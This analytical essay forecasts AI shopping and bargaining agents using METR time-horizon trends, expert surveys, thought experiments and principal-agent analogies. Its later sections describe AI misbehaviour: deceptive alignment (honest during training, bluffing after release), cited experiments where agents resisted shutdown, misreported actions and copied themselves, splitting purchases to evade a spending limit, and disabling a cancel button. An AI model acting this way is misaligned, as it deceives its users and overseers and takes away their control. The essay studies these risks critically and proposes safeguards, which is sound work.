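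Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts that model's horizon at 16 hours or more, but METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Even the Opus 4.6 figure is very rough, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its upper limit.

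METR's estimate of how quickly horizons double depends on where the trend starts. They doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 131 days if only models released since 2023 are counted.

### Extending the line

If the doubling continues, the horizon at a future date is

H(t) = H0 × 2^((t − t0)/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the starting date t0, and d is the doubling time. Take 16 hours on 8 May 2026 as the start. The end of 2027 is 602 days later. With a doubling time of 131 days, that is 4.6 doublings, which multiplies the horizon by about 24 and gives 390 hours. With 196 days it is 3.07 doublings, a multiple of 8.4, and 135 hours. The table does the same for the start and end of the period in the specification.

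| Date | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 56 hours | 37 hours |
| 31 December 2027 | 390 hours | 135 hours |
| 31 December 2029 | 18,500 hours | 1,800 hours |

A full-time job is about 2,000 hours a year. So by the end of 2029 the model could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a full-time worker either nine years or eleven months, depending on which estimate from the same organisation's data is used.

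An error in the starting value matters less than an error in the doubling time because it doesn't grow over time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 131 days, an error that size changes the date of reaching a given horizon by about five months. By comparison, mistaking a doubling time of 131 days for 196 changes the projection for 2029 tenfold.

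Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated in the autumn of 2026 that the best available models had horizons of 30 to 40 hours. The formula gives 32 hours for 20 November with the slower doubling time and 45 with the faster one. Todd's estimate gives some support to the slower doubling time. However, he also extrapolated from past trends, using an index of benchmark scores, so the two estimates aren't independent.

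### How much a straight line proves

Alfred Nordmann has complained that people treat logarithmic plots as laws of history. Each step up a logarithmic axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so steady doubling appears as a straight line, and people are tempted to assume the line will continue. He was criticizing grand charts that show all of technological history accelerating towards some climax.

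METR's plot is stronger evidence than that, because it shows repeated measurements of one defined quantity, and a few disappointing models would break the trend. METR also compared curves and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises faster than any exponential. It has seen no sign that the growth of horizons is slowing, so it considers a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, a poor fit. Growth could still level off, since the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, and METR notes that small differences in the early data would give very different estimates of the ceiling.

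The choice of axis also affects how the trend looks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. In the new fit, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on a logarithmic axis.

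Nordmann's complaint also applies to the causes of the trend. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes companies competing to beat each other's horizons, and hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres and chips in the hope that the trend will continue. If investors lost patience, the trend could slow without any change in what is technically possible. An analyst can reasonably rely on it for the next doubling or two, but would do better to treat the 2029 row of the table as a pair of scenarios.

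### Why half the time is not good enough

People who let an assistant spend their money will want it to work nearly every time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on only 50% success "does not address reliable performance". METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview at about 4 hours.

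If we take 16 hours as its 50% horizon, the two figures make b equal to 1, so the chance of success on a task of T hours is 16/(16 + T). That is 94% for a one-hour task. The chance reaches 98% only for tasks that take a person less than 20 minutes, and 99% only for tasks that take less than 10. The curve is least reliable for such short tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and Fithian's result suggests that short tasks don't follow the curve. Still, the calculation gives an idea of how quickly a 16-hour horizon shrinks when the user wants dependable work.

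Small errors also add up over a long series of steps. Suppose the bargaining assistant makes ten purchases in a month, and each takes five steps, in which it reads the listing, makes an offer, answers the reply, accepts, and pays. If each step is right 98% of the time and the steps are independent, a single purchase goes through without errors about 90% of the time, but the probability that all 50 steps succeed is 0.98^50, or about 36%. For a 90% chance of a month without errors, each step would have to be right 99.8% of the time.

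Real errors are rarely independent. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. A bargaining assistant might handle ordinary listings correctly every time and misread every listing where the seller hides a fault. More than 36% of users would then have a month without errors. But trying again wouldn't help the others, and a dishonest seller who discovered the weakness could use it against any user.

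Published scores often don't distinguish these cases. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI's newest model answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 91% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt would get about that score, and so would a model that was always right on the same five-eighths of the questions and always wrong on the rest.

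If developers added software checks that caught and repaired nine mistakes out of ten, the failure rate per step would fall from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance of a month without failures would rise to 90%. Software can easily check that a price is under $100, but checking that a seller's photographs don't conceal a cracked frame is about as hard as the original task. The mistakes the assistant is likely to make are therefore also the hardest to catch.

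METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes haggling difficult. By METR's own account, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, none of the tasks involves dealing with another autonomous agent, few require the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalise mistakes. A bargaining assistant has an opponent and a budget, and it can't always undo a purchase, so the horizon is poor evidence about haggling. Witkin goes further and argues that the benchmark gives almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. That is too strong for programmers, whose work at least resembles the tasks.

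### Gains on tests and gains at work

Analysts can now compare test results with real work because AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do tasks assigned by the companies' own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in at least once. Its November update estimates how often agents finish tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

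Naam calculates that at 80% success these agents can handle real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google, compared with 4 hours on the benchmark. Some of the gap arises because METR times hired professionals who are new to the work, while the companies' times come from their own researchers, who already know it. Naam concedes that the charts may be right about the benchmark, and OpenAI's numbers show agents improving quickly on real work too, from a much lower starting point.

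METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new test includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Capabilities kept growing exponentially on work that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

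Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where success is easy to check. In a negotiation, the price is easy to check, but it is much harder to check whether the seller understood the offer or whether the assistant's methods would have embarrassed the user. So assistants will probably get better at lowering the price before they learn when to stop, and a forecast of their overall skill would not show this difference.

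### Whether the pace is changing

A trend fitted to past models will underestimate progress if AI speeds up its own development. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, looking for signs of this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

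The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure is 1.4. METR thinks perhaps 80% of the present acceleration comes from AI, and is confident that faster growth in the computation used to train models didn't cause it. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

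According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it favours tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. More automation could push the pace up again. Outsiders can't easily settle these questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster.

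If horizons also doubled 1.9 times as fast as the 131-day trend, the doubling time would be 69 days, and the earlier formula would give a horizon of about 6,800 hours at the end of 2027, compared with 390 or 135 hours. Nobody has shown that horizons follow Anthropic's index this way, but METR's evidence makes it risky to treat the faster of the two published trends as an upper limit on growth.

### Asking experts

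Experts can consider things that trend lines leave out, such as a new law or a shortage of chips, but their answers depend heavily on how the questions are asked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey of a few hundred computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, and to members of the public.

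The organisers of an expert forecasting panel first need questions whose answers can be checked later. For example, they could ask whether, by 31 December 2028, any of five named companies will let ordinary customers in the United States authorise an agent to make binding purchases of up to $100 without approving each one. "Will AI be good at negotiating?" is too vague, because two experts could agree about the future and still answer differently. Experts reply with a probability. If the question is about a quantity, such as the share of second-hand sales that agents negotiate, they can give the values they think the truth has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below, which shows how unsure they are as well as their best guess. They also write down their reasons, so readers can see whether a disagreement is about technology or about customers.

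Forecasters must also choose how to combine the answers. Suppose five experts give the purchase question probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 10% and the mean is 19%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 12%. The 60% answer pulls the mean to nearly double the median, which is reasonable only if that expert knows something the others don't. The experts' written reasons may help show whether that is the case.

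Wording can make an even bigger difference. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, asking some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify, and it suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Asking the same question in two ways is an easy test for this. Another check on experts is to score the probabilities they gave in the past, but this only works for questions whose answers are now known.

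### Testing a developer's promises

A lot of what people believe about future assistants comes from the companies that sell them. Federica Lucivero, Tsjalling Swierstra and Marianne Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, point out that promises about new technology are partly attempts to win money and support, so an ethicist shouldn't take them as neutral forecasts. They recommend asking whether the technology will work, whether people will use it, and whether it is wanted.

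Suppose a developer promises every household an expert negotiator by 2028. Whether the assistant will work depends on what "expert" means. If it means writing persuasive messages and getting a fair price for a bicycle, today's models can almost do this. If it means acting on a household's behalf for a month without a costly mistake, the relevant evidence is the error rate per purchase, and the developer should publish it. An analyst should also ask who tested the assistant and whether the sellers in the test were trying to cheat it.

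Even if the assistant negotiates well, people may not use it as the developer expects, by setting sensible limits and reading its reports. Some may set the limit to the maximum on the first day and never check on it again. Others may approve every offer by hand, which would leave the assistant only writing messages. This second group could be large, judging by the shoppers who so far trust agents to search but not to pay.

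The promise also assumes that households want to bargain harder. Many people dislike haggling and would gladly hand it over, but they might be just as happy with fixed prices. Sellers' preferences matter too, and a household that sells its old furniture is both a buyer and a seller. Having the product may also change what people want. For example, a hard-luck story may come to seem as normal as a flattering photograph. But people who already approve of bluffing can't use that prediction as proof that bluffing is acceptable.

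### Sorting what remains uncertain

*Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty* (Priyanka Nanayakkara, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Jessica Hullman, 2020) treats predictions about a technology's consequences as scenarios built in stages, and describes the kinds of uncertainty that arise along the way. This has an advantage over giving a single confidence level, because different kinds of uncertainty call for different responses.

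In the bargaining scenario, the first uncertainty is what the assistant will be able to do. Nobody yet knows how often an assistant of 2028 will overlook a hidden fault, but a developer could find out fairly easily by testing it on a few thousand listings, some of them fraudulent. There is more uncertainty about use, such as how many sellers will have assistants of their own, and early sales figures will reduce it only slowly. The consequences are even harder to predict because people will adapt to the assistants. If sellers raise their asking prices by 10% to allow for haggling, an assistant that wins 10% discounts gains its user almost nothing, however skilled it is. Finally, people disagree about whether a bluff wrongs the seller, and better data about prices wouldn't resolve that. An analyst who combined all four uncertainties in a statement such as "we are 60% confident that assistants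 will benefit users" would give the developer no idea what to test.

The analyst can at least give a range for the assistant's own reliability. If each step is right 98% of the time, about one purchase in ten goes wrong, or roughly one a month for a user who makes ten. At 99.8%, about one in a hundred goes wrong, or one every ten months. We can't tell from the time horizon which figure will be nearer the truth in 2028, so later arguments should be tried with both. The $100 limit might be a sensible precaution at the lower error rate and far too high at the higher one.

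## Reasoning from thought experiments, human agents and earlier technologies

Error rates and time horizons measure how well assistants do things they already do. They are little help in predicting behaviour that no assistant has yet shown, such as a buyer's assistant recognising that the seller's assistant runs on the same model and secretly agreeing on a price with it. For that, analysts have to reason from imagined cases, from people who do similar jobs, or from older technologies.

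### When scale brings new behaviour

A little uranium does nothing special, but enough packed together starts a nuclear reaction. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt (2022) used this example in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* to explain emergence, by which he means changes in kind that come from changes in amount.

He gave four examples from machine learning. Cheaper storage made it practical to learn from large amounts of data. In 2021 money, a gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Faster hardware later made it possible to train neural networks with many layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, though nobody had trained it to do so. Its translation score rose from 5 to 25 as the model grew from 100 million to 400 million adjustable values. In the last example, called grokking, a network got all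 its training problems right after 1,000 steps of training but failed almost every new one. By a million steps it could solve nearly all the new ones too.

In an *Appendix*, Steinhardt admitted that extrapolating from only four cases is "pretty sketchy", so he looked at other sciences. He found that emergence is very common in them, especially in biology, and concluded that we should expect it in AI by default.

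*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two ways the word "emergent" is now used. In the broad sense, everything a neural network can do is emergent, because developers design only its simple structure and the training procedure. In the narrow sense, an ability is emergent if it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. Researchers can predict fairly well how accurately a larger model will guess the next word, but those predictions don't show which skills the model will have.

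This is consistent with METR's smooth trend, because a score averaged over many tasks can rise steadily while individual tasks go from impossible to easy at different times. An analyst of bargaining assistants could therefore trust the trend in general skill and still have no warning that assistants were about to start colluding on prices, because the measured rate of collusion would have been zero until then.

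Steinhardt's last claim in his series *More Is Different for AI* is that well-chosen experiments on present systems can still reveal a lot about future ones. One of his examples is the discovery in 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make a network misidentify it. As far as he knew in 2022, every network since had the same weakness, despite large changes in how people built them. So someone will probably find a way to alter the listings that a bargaining assistant reads in 2028 so that they mislead it.

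### Perfect optimisers and other anchors

An anchor is a source of expectations about future AI. In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, Steinhardt observed that most people use only two anchors, current systems and humans. Someone using the human anchor looks for things that people do well and machines do badly, and expects later machines to do them. Steinhardt considers this useful but risky, because comparisons with people are very persuasive but have a mixed record at best.

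Steinhardt's third anchor is an imagined perfect optimiser. The analyst asks what a system would do if it always found the best possible way of reaching its goal. The best-known example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclip factories because its goal is to make paperclips. Steinhardt values this anchor because it often contradicts the other two and so can reveal what they miss. But he thinks its users neglect facts about real neural networks. These networks often extend what they have learned in natural ways and change gradually during training, and researchers can look inside them. Thought experiments also tend to get the details wrong. Early ones imagined a single AI far ahead of all other technology, whereas he expected many systems of varying ability, which is what now exists.

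*ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes* works through a case called deceptive alignment. Suppose a developer trains a negotiating assistant by rewarding honest offers, but the assistant somehow comes to aim only at the lowest price. If it is short-sighted, it bluffs during training, and the developer trains the bluffing out. If it plans ahead, it makes honest offers throughout training to keep its aim from being changed, then starts to bluff after release. The more capable assistant passes every test even though it has the same aim as the short-sighted one.

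Steinhardt at first thought this "pretty crazy and implausible", then noticed that his main reason was that the systems of the day were bad at long-term planning, which could change. He still had other doubts. An honest assistant would do just as well in training, so the rewards don't favour a deceptive one. Most agents, including people, don't maximise any single quantity, and detailed stories about the future are almost always wrong. He came to expect something similar but different in many details, and became more interested in checking how a model reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves.

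### Weighing the anchors

Steinhardt then gave each anchor a rough weight, following good forecasters, who average over several ways of looking at a question. The weights add up to 10.7, so each anchor's share is its weight divided by 10.7.

| Anchor | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Current machine learning | 4 | 37.4% |
| Complex systems | 3 | 28.0% |
| Thought experiments | 2 | 18.7% |
| Evolution | 0.5 | 4.7% |
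| The economy | 0.4 | 3.7% |
| Humans | 0.3 | 2.8% |
| Corporations | 0.2 | 1.9% |
| Biological systems | 0.2 | 1.9% |
| Non-human animals | 0.1 | 0.9% |

Complex systems, such as markets, traffic and ecosystems, have many parts that keep adapting to one another. Humans get little weight partly because they are a single example, whereas the top three are broad classes. Steinhardt thinks it is just as defensible to give thought experiments twice the weight of current systems, but not to give either one five times the weight of the other, as he believes many people in effect do.

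A specific question makes the weights easier to understand. The bargaining assistant must ask before it spends more than $100 on anything. Will more than one in a hundred assistants, at some point in 2029, avoid asking by splitting a purchase, for example by paying $90 for a bicycle's frame and $90 for its wheels?

- Present agents do sometimes evade a limit, but a developer can easily add up payments to the same seller. Say 20%.
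- In a complex system the sellers adapt too. They would notice that things under $100 sell without a question and would list their bicycles in parts, so the practice could spread without any assistant planning it. Say 50%.
- A perfect optimiser told to get the bicycle would treat the limit as an obstacle. Say 70%.
- The six smaller anchors point both ways. Employees split purchases to stay under approval limits, but most don't. Say 40% for all of them together.

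The weighted average is (4 × 20 + 3 × 50 + 2 × 70 + 1.7 × 40) / 10.7, or about 41%. Swapping the weights of current systems and thought experiments raises it to 50%. I made up the four percentages, so the result is no more reliable than they are. The exercise is still useful because an analyst who relied on current systems alone would have said 20% and might never have thought of the sellers. The result also changes less with the weights than people who argue about anchors might expect, and at either 41% or 50% it would be worth adding up the payments.

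If an idea comes from one of the three main anchors and Steinhardt can't strongly rule it out after an hour's thought, he thinks there is at least a 30% chance that the other two will eventually support it.

### What has happened since 2022

That rule has held up quite well for the idea that agents might resist their operators. Steinhardt's original reason for dismissing deceptive alignment has become much weaker, since time horizons have grown from seconds to many hours. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, cites experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. Researchers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show that agents can act this way, but not how often they would. Studies such as *Instrumental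 Choices* (2026) now try to measure that tendency.

The match with the thought experiments is loose, though. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the theories mainly concerned agents trained by reinforcement learning, while today's assistants begin as predictors of human text. An assistant might resist shutdown because it calculated that shutdown would stop it finishing its task, or because the stories it learned from are full of machines that do so. Someone reasoning from a perfect optimiser would consider only the first explanation, but a developer would need a different remedy for each.

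### Why almost any goal might lead to trouble

Chin attributes the behaviour to instrumental convergence, a much older idea than language models. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012 and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), that very different goals would give capable agents some of the same reasons for action. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains how the idea supports a warning of catastrophe. The steps are roughly these:

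1. The agent has a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake.
2. It chooses whichever action it expects to serve that goal best.
3. Whatever the goal is, the agent will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, has more money and information, and still has the same goal tomorrow.
4. So it has reason to avoid shutdown, gather resources and protect its goal from change.
5. Before release, nobody can be very confident that training has removed this tendency, because being intelligent doesn't guarantee having good goals and because giving an AI the goals we want is hard.
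6. An agent far more capable than people would probably succeed, and that could be disastrous for us.

The bargaining assistant could have a reason to disable the cancel button without fearing death. Suppose it has a 90% chance of getting the bicycle if nobody interrupts it, and there is a 30% chance that the user will press the button first. If it leaves the button alone, it succeeds 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9). If it disables the button, it succeeds 90% of the time. If only getting the bicycle counts, disabling the button is the better choice. The assistant would also have a reason to delay returning any leftover money, since that money would help with later offers.

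This conclusion holds only if the assistant values nothing but buying the bicycle. If a successful purchase is worth 1 and the assistant also treats overriding its user as a loss of 0.3, disabling the button is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. That is less than the 0.63 it expects from leaving the button alone, so it leaves it alone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the more general point that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together.

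In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad develops this into the most thorough criticism of the argument. He distinguishes the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. Money would help him with most of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The warning of catastrophe depends on an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Hardly any of the many people who want a salary also want to rule the world. So an agent can be extremely capable without pursuing one fixed goal regardless of everything else.

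Defenders reply that machines might have goals as narrow as the one in the example, because developers reward something that only resembles what they want. Thorstad discusses an agent that was trained to minimise the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, came to collect keys for their own sake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run trials.

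Thorstad answers that mistakes like these come from simple agents, or from goals that somebody had to write as a formula. Language models take goals in ordinary words and know a lot about what people mean. When he gave GPT-4o the cancer task and asked whether it would infect everyone, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Today's assistants would likewise understand that "get me the bicycle cheaply" doesn't mean stealing it.

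I find this convincing about understanding but much less convincing about behaviour. Thorstad's evidence is what a model replied when he asked, and an agent halfway through a job is under different pressures. The agents Chin describes presumably knew that people disapprove of lying. However, the argument for narrow goals isn't evidence that an assistant will try to overthrow anyone. At most, it supports the claim that an assistant trained hard on closing deals may give too little weight to everything else, and a developer can test to what degree it does.

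### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and prove that, in a certain sense, most goals favour keeping options open.

Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of three states (off, A or B), and the states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. "Off" has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders, so in the other four the agent does better by staying on. With 99 states besides "off", shutdown would be best in only 1% of the orders.

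The real theorems cover agents that keep moving between states and care somewhat less about later rewards. Power at a state s is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count, V* is the total reward from acting as well as possible, R(s) is the reward for the present state, and E averages over the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present reward, so only the agent's influence over the future counts. Roughly, if the futures open to an agent after one choice include a copy of the futures open after another, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. Shutdown opens only one future, so other choices are nearly always favoured over it. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner softened an early version of the claim because one of the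 relationships behind it was "a bit tautological".

Thorstad has criticised such proofs since *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). One of his objections is that resisting shutdown matters mainly when an agent is already doing something its operators want to stop, and a proof that it would resist doesn't show that it would have dangerous aims. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would also gather resources at others' expense, but they don't prove it.

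Thorstad also replaces the model's single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. By the same counting argument, most arrangements of rewards now favour going to Dreamland. If we accept that argument, we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if we think a clever agent would see that counting sheep for ever is much like being off, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

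His other objection is that training doesn't assign rewards at random. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in theory have had those values reversed, but it isn't just luck that they weren't. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of ways of assigning values that favour crime, without making the person any more likely to commit one.

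Tarsney's reply defends part of the claim. He drops rewards and states, and considers an agent that chooses between sets of lotteries, where a lottery gives each outcome a probability. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should then expect it to be at least as likely to choose the option that gives it more power as the one that gives it less, and on some definitions strictly more likely.

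But he also proves that many options can't be ranked by power. Suppose an assistant has two ways to get one of four bicycles. The first lets it rule out one bicycle and get one of the other three at random. The second gives it a one-in-two chance of getting a bicycle it chooses and a one-in-six chance of getting each of the others. A user who dislikes one bicycle and likes the others equally would prefer the first option, which is certain to succeed, while the second has a five-in-six chance. A user who wants one particular bicycle would prefer the second, which has a one-in-two chance of getting it rather than one in three. Neither option gives more power in general, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the goal.

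Tarsney concludes that the argument predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It predicts much less about agents in a crowded world like ours, where grabbing power is risky and takes resources. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry, though he doesn't claim that real agents' goals will be close to random.

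The bargaining assistant is clearly in the crowded world, because it has at most $300 a month and deals with other assistants, suspicious sellers and a payment company that can freeze its account. So the thought experiment gives its developer almost no reason to fear a takeover. But it suggests some simple precautions, such as putting the cancel button in software the assistant can't alter, and checking whether assistants take longer to obey a cancellation when they are close to a deal.

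### Human agents

An estate agent on a 1.5% commission earns an extra $150 if a house sells for $10,000 more, while the owner gains $9,850. If getting the higher price would take two more weeks of viewings, the agent may well advise the owner to accept the first offer. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, in which one person acts for another but has somewhat different interests and knows things the other can't easily check. The usual remedies are to pay for results, monitor the agent, and punish disloyalty.

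For some jobs the law adds fiduciary duties, which require the agent to put the client's interests first. A lawyer must keep a client's secrets, pass on settlement offers and avoid conflicts of interest. A property broker generally has to follow the client's lawful instructions, keep the client's top price confidential and disclose any personal stake in the deal. In many American states a broker may act for both buyer and seller only if both consent.

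These duties protect the client, but lawyers also have duties to the other side. The American Bar Association's Model Rules forbid a lawyer to make a false statement of material fact to a third person. According to an official comment, statements about what settlement a client would accept are, by convention, ordinarily not treated as statements of fact. So a lawyer could probably say "my client won't go above $55" even if the client would, but "my client can't afford more than $55" is riskier because it describes the client's finances. The second statement is close to what the assistant told the bicycle seller. A developer could adopt this distinction unchanged.

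Several features carry over to software. A user could read every message the assistant sends, but few would, so the assistant still has information the user lacks. A conflict of interest can exist too, because the company that trains the assistant may earn a commission even though the assistant doesn't. *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control*, another essay by Steinhardt, mentions managers who harm their own company to get promoted. If a developer promotes the staff whose assistant completes the most purchases, the assistant will probably learn to agree to purchases too soon.

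This gets much worse when a seller owns the assistant. If a marketplace takes 10% of every sale and also supplies the buyers' assistants, it earns $7.50 when the bicycle sells for $75 and $6.50 when the assistant talks the price down to $65. A broker would hardly risk a reputation for one dollar, but over a million sales the difference is a million dollars, and one change in training would make every copy of the assistant bargain slightly less hard. The fiduciary rule against undisclosed conflicts of interest fits this case well, provided it binds the company as well as the software.

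Other features don't carry over:

- Threats and pay don't work in the same way. A broker who cheats can lose a licence and a living, whereas an assistant has neither. Courts can punish the developer, and the developer can retrain the assistant.
- One model can be on both sides. Two copies with separate records needn't share the buyer's top price, so the strict human rule against acting for both may be unnecessary. But each copy can guess how the other will bluff, since it would bluff the same way.
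- Copies make the same mistakes. A broker who can't spot a cracked frame harms a few dozen clients, but a model with that weakness harms all its users in the same week. *Complex Systems Are Hard to Control* recommends a variety of models partly because they can act as checks on each other, while noting that varied goals might have worse effects on the whole.
- At great speed, consulting the client stops being practical. A broker can phone before accepting an offer. An assistant that closes a deal in two seconds has to rely on limits the user set earlier, so more of its loyalty depends on those limits being sensible.
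- A company can erase an assistant's memory of the buyer's top price once the sale is over, which nobody can do to a broker.

Comparing AI assistants to human agents is more useful for choosing rules than for predicting conduct. Steinhardt gives the comparison little weight for prediction, which is reasonable because an assistant lacks the worries about rent and reputation that explain much of what brokers do. But the rules for brokers reflect what clients and their opponents have needed protection from, and people will still need that protection when the broker is a program.

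### Earlier technologies

Steinhardt's uranium analogy is a good example of a historical analogy because he says where it breaks down. The first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction took place in a uranium pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in an abandoned football stadium in Chicago. The pile contained 12,400 pounds of uranium metal in 57 layers. It would have done nothing with 56 layers, but with 57, if left alone, it would have consumed itself within two hours and killed everyone nearby. Fermi knew from theory and careful measurement where the threshold was. He had cadmium rods that could slow the reaction, and he ran it at half a watt for several minutes before shutting it down.

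As with Fermi's reactor, one more addition could make a harmless system dangerous, so similar precautions apply: adding a little at a time, measuring after each step, and having the brake ready before starting. A marketplace could let bargaining assistants handle 5% of sales, then 10%, and watch prices and complaints at each stage. But it would lack Fermi's knowledge. Steinhardt says that AI has neither a cadmium rod nor a way to measure how close the threshold is. A marketplace that saw no trouble at 10% would therefore have learned little about 40%.

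Computer chips have supplied a more misleading analogy. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, as Moore's law predicted, and people came to expect similar progress from technology in general. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) points out that the computer industry used the law as a roadmap, which helped make it true. Companies planned their factories around the next doubling because they expected their suppliers and rivals to do the same. No such plan existed for extending human life or connecting brains to machines, so the progress in chips gave no reason to expect either soon.

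The same mistake is easy to make with assistants. Their skill may keep doubling on some measure, but the discount they get on a $75 bicycle can't double for long, because the seller will refuse to sell if the price falls too low. There is also no roadmap for how much sellers will trust assistants.

### Tests for an analogy or an imagined case

An analyst can put the same few questions to a story about a perfect optimiser and to a comparison with brokers or chips.

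- **Which feature produces the result, and does the assistant have it?** The estate agent's bad advice comes from the commission. If neither the assistant nor its developer earns more from a quick sale, the comparison gives no reason to expect bad advice.
- **Does the conclusion survive a harmless change in the description?** Thorstad's Dreamland is this test applied to the theorems.
- **What happens when the missing parts go back in?** Thought experiments remove other goals, other agents and costs to make the reasoning manageable. In the cancel-button example, adding a modest dislike of overriding the user reversed the answer.
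- **Is there an equally good comparison that points the other way?** An assistant resembles a broker in some respects and a vending machine in others, and nobody expects loyalty from a vending machine. An analyst who can't think of a rival comparison probably hasn't looked for long.
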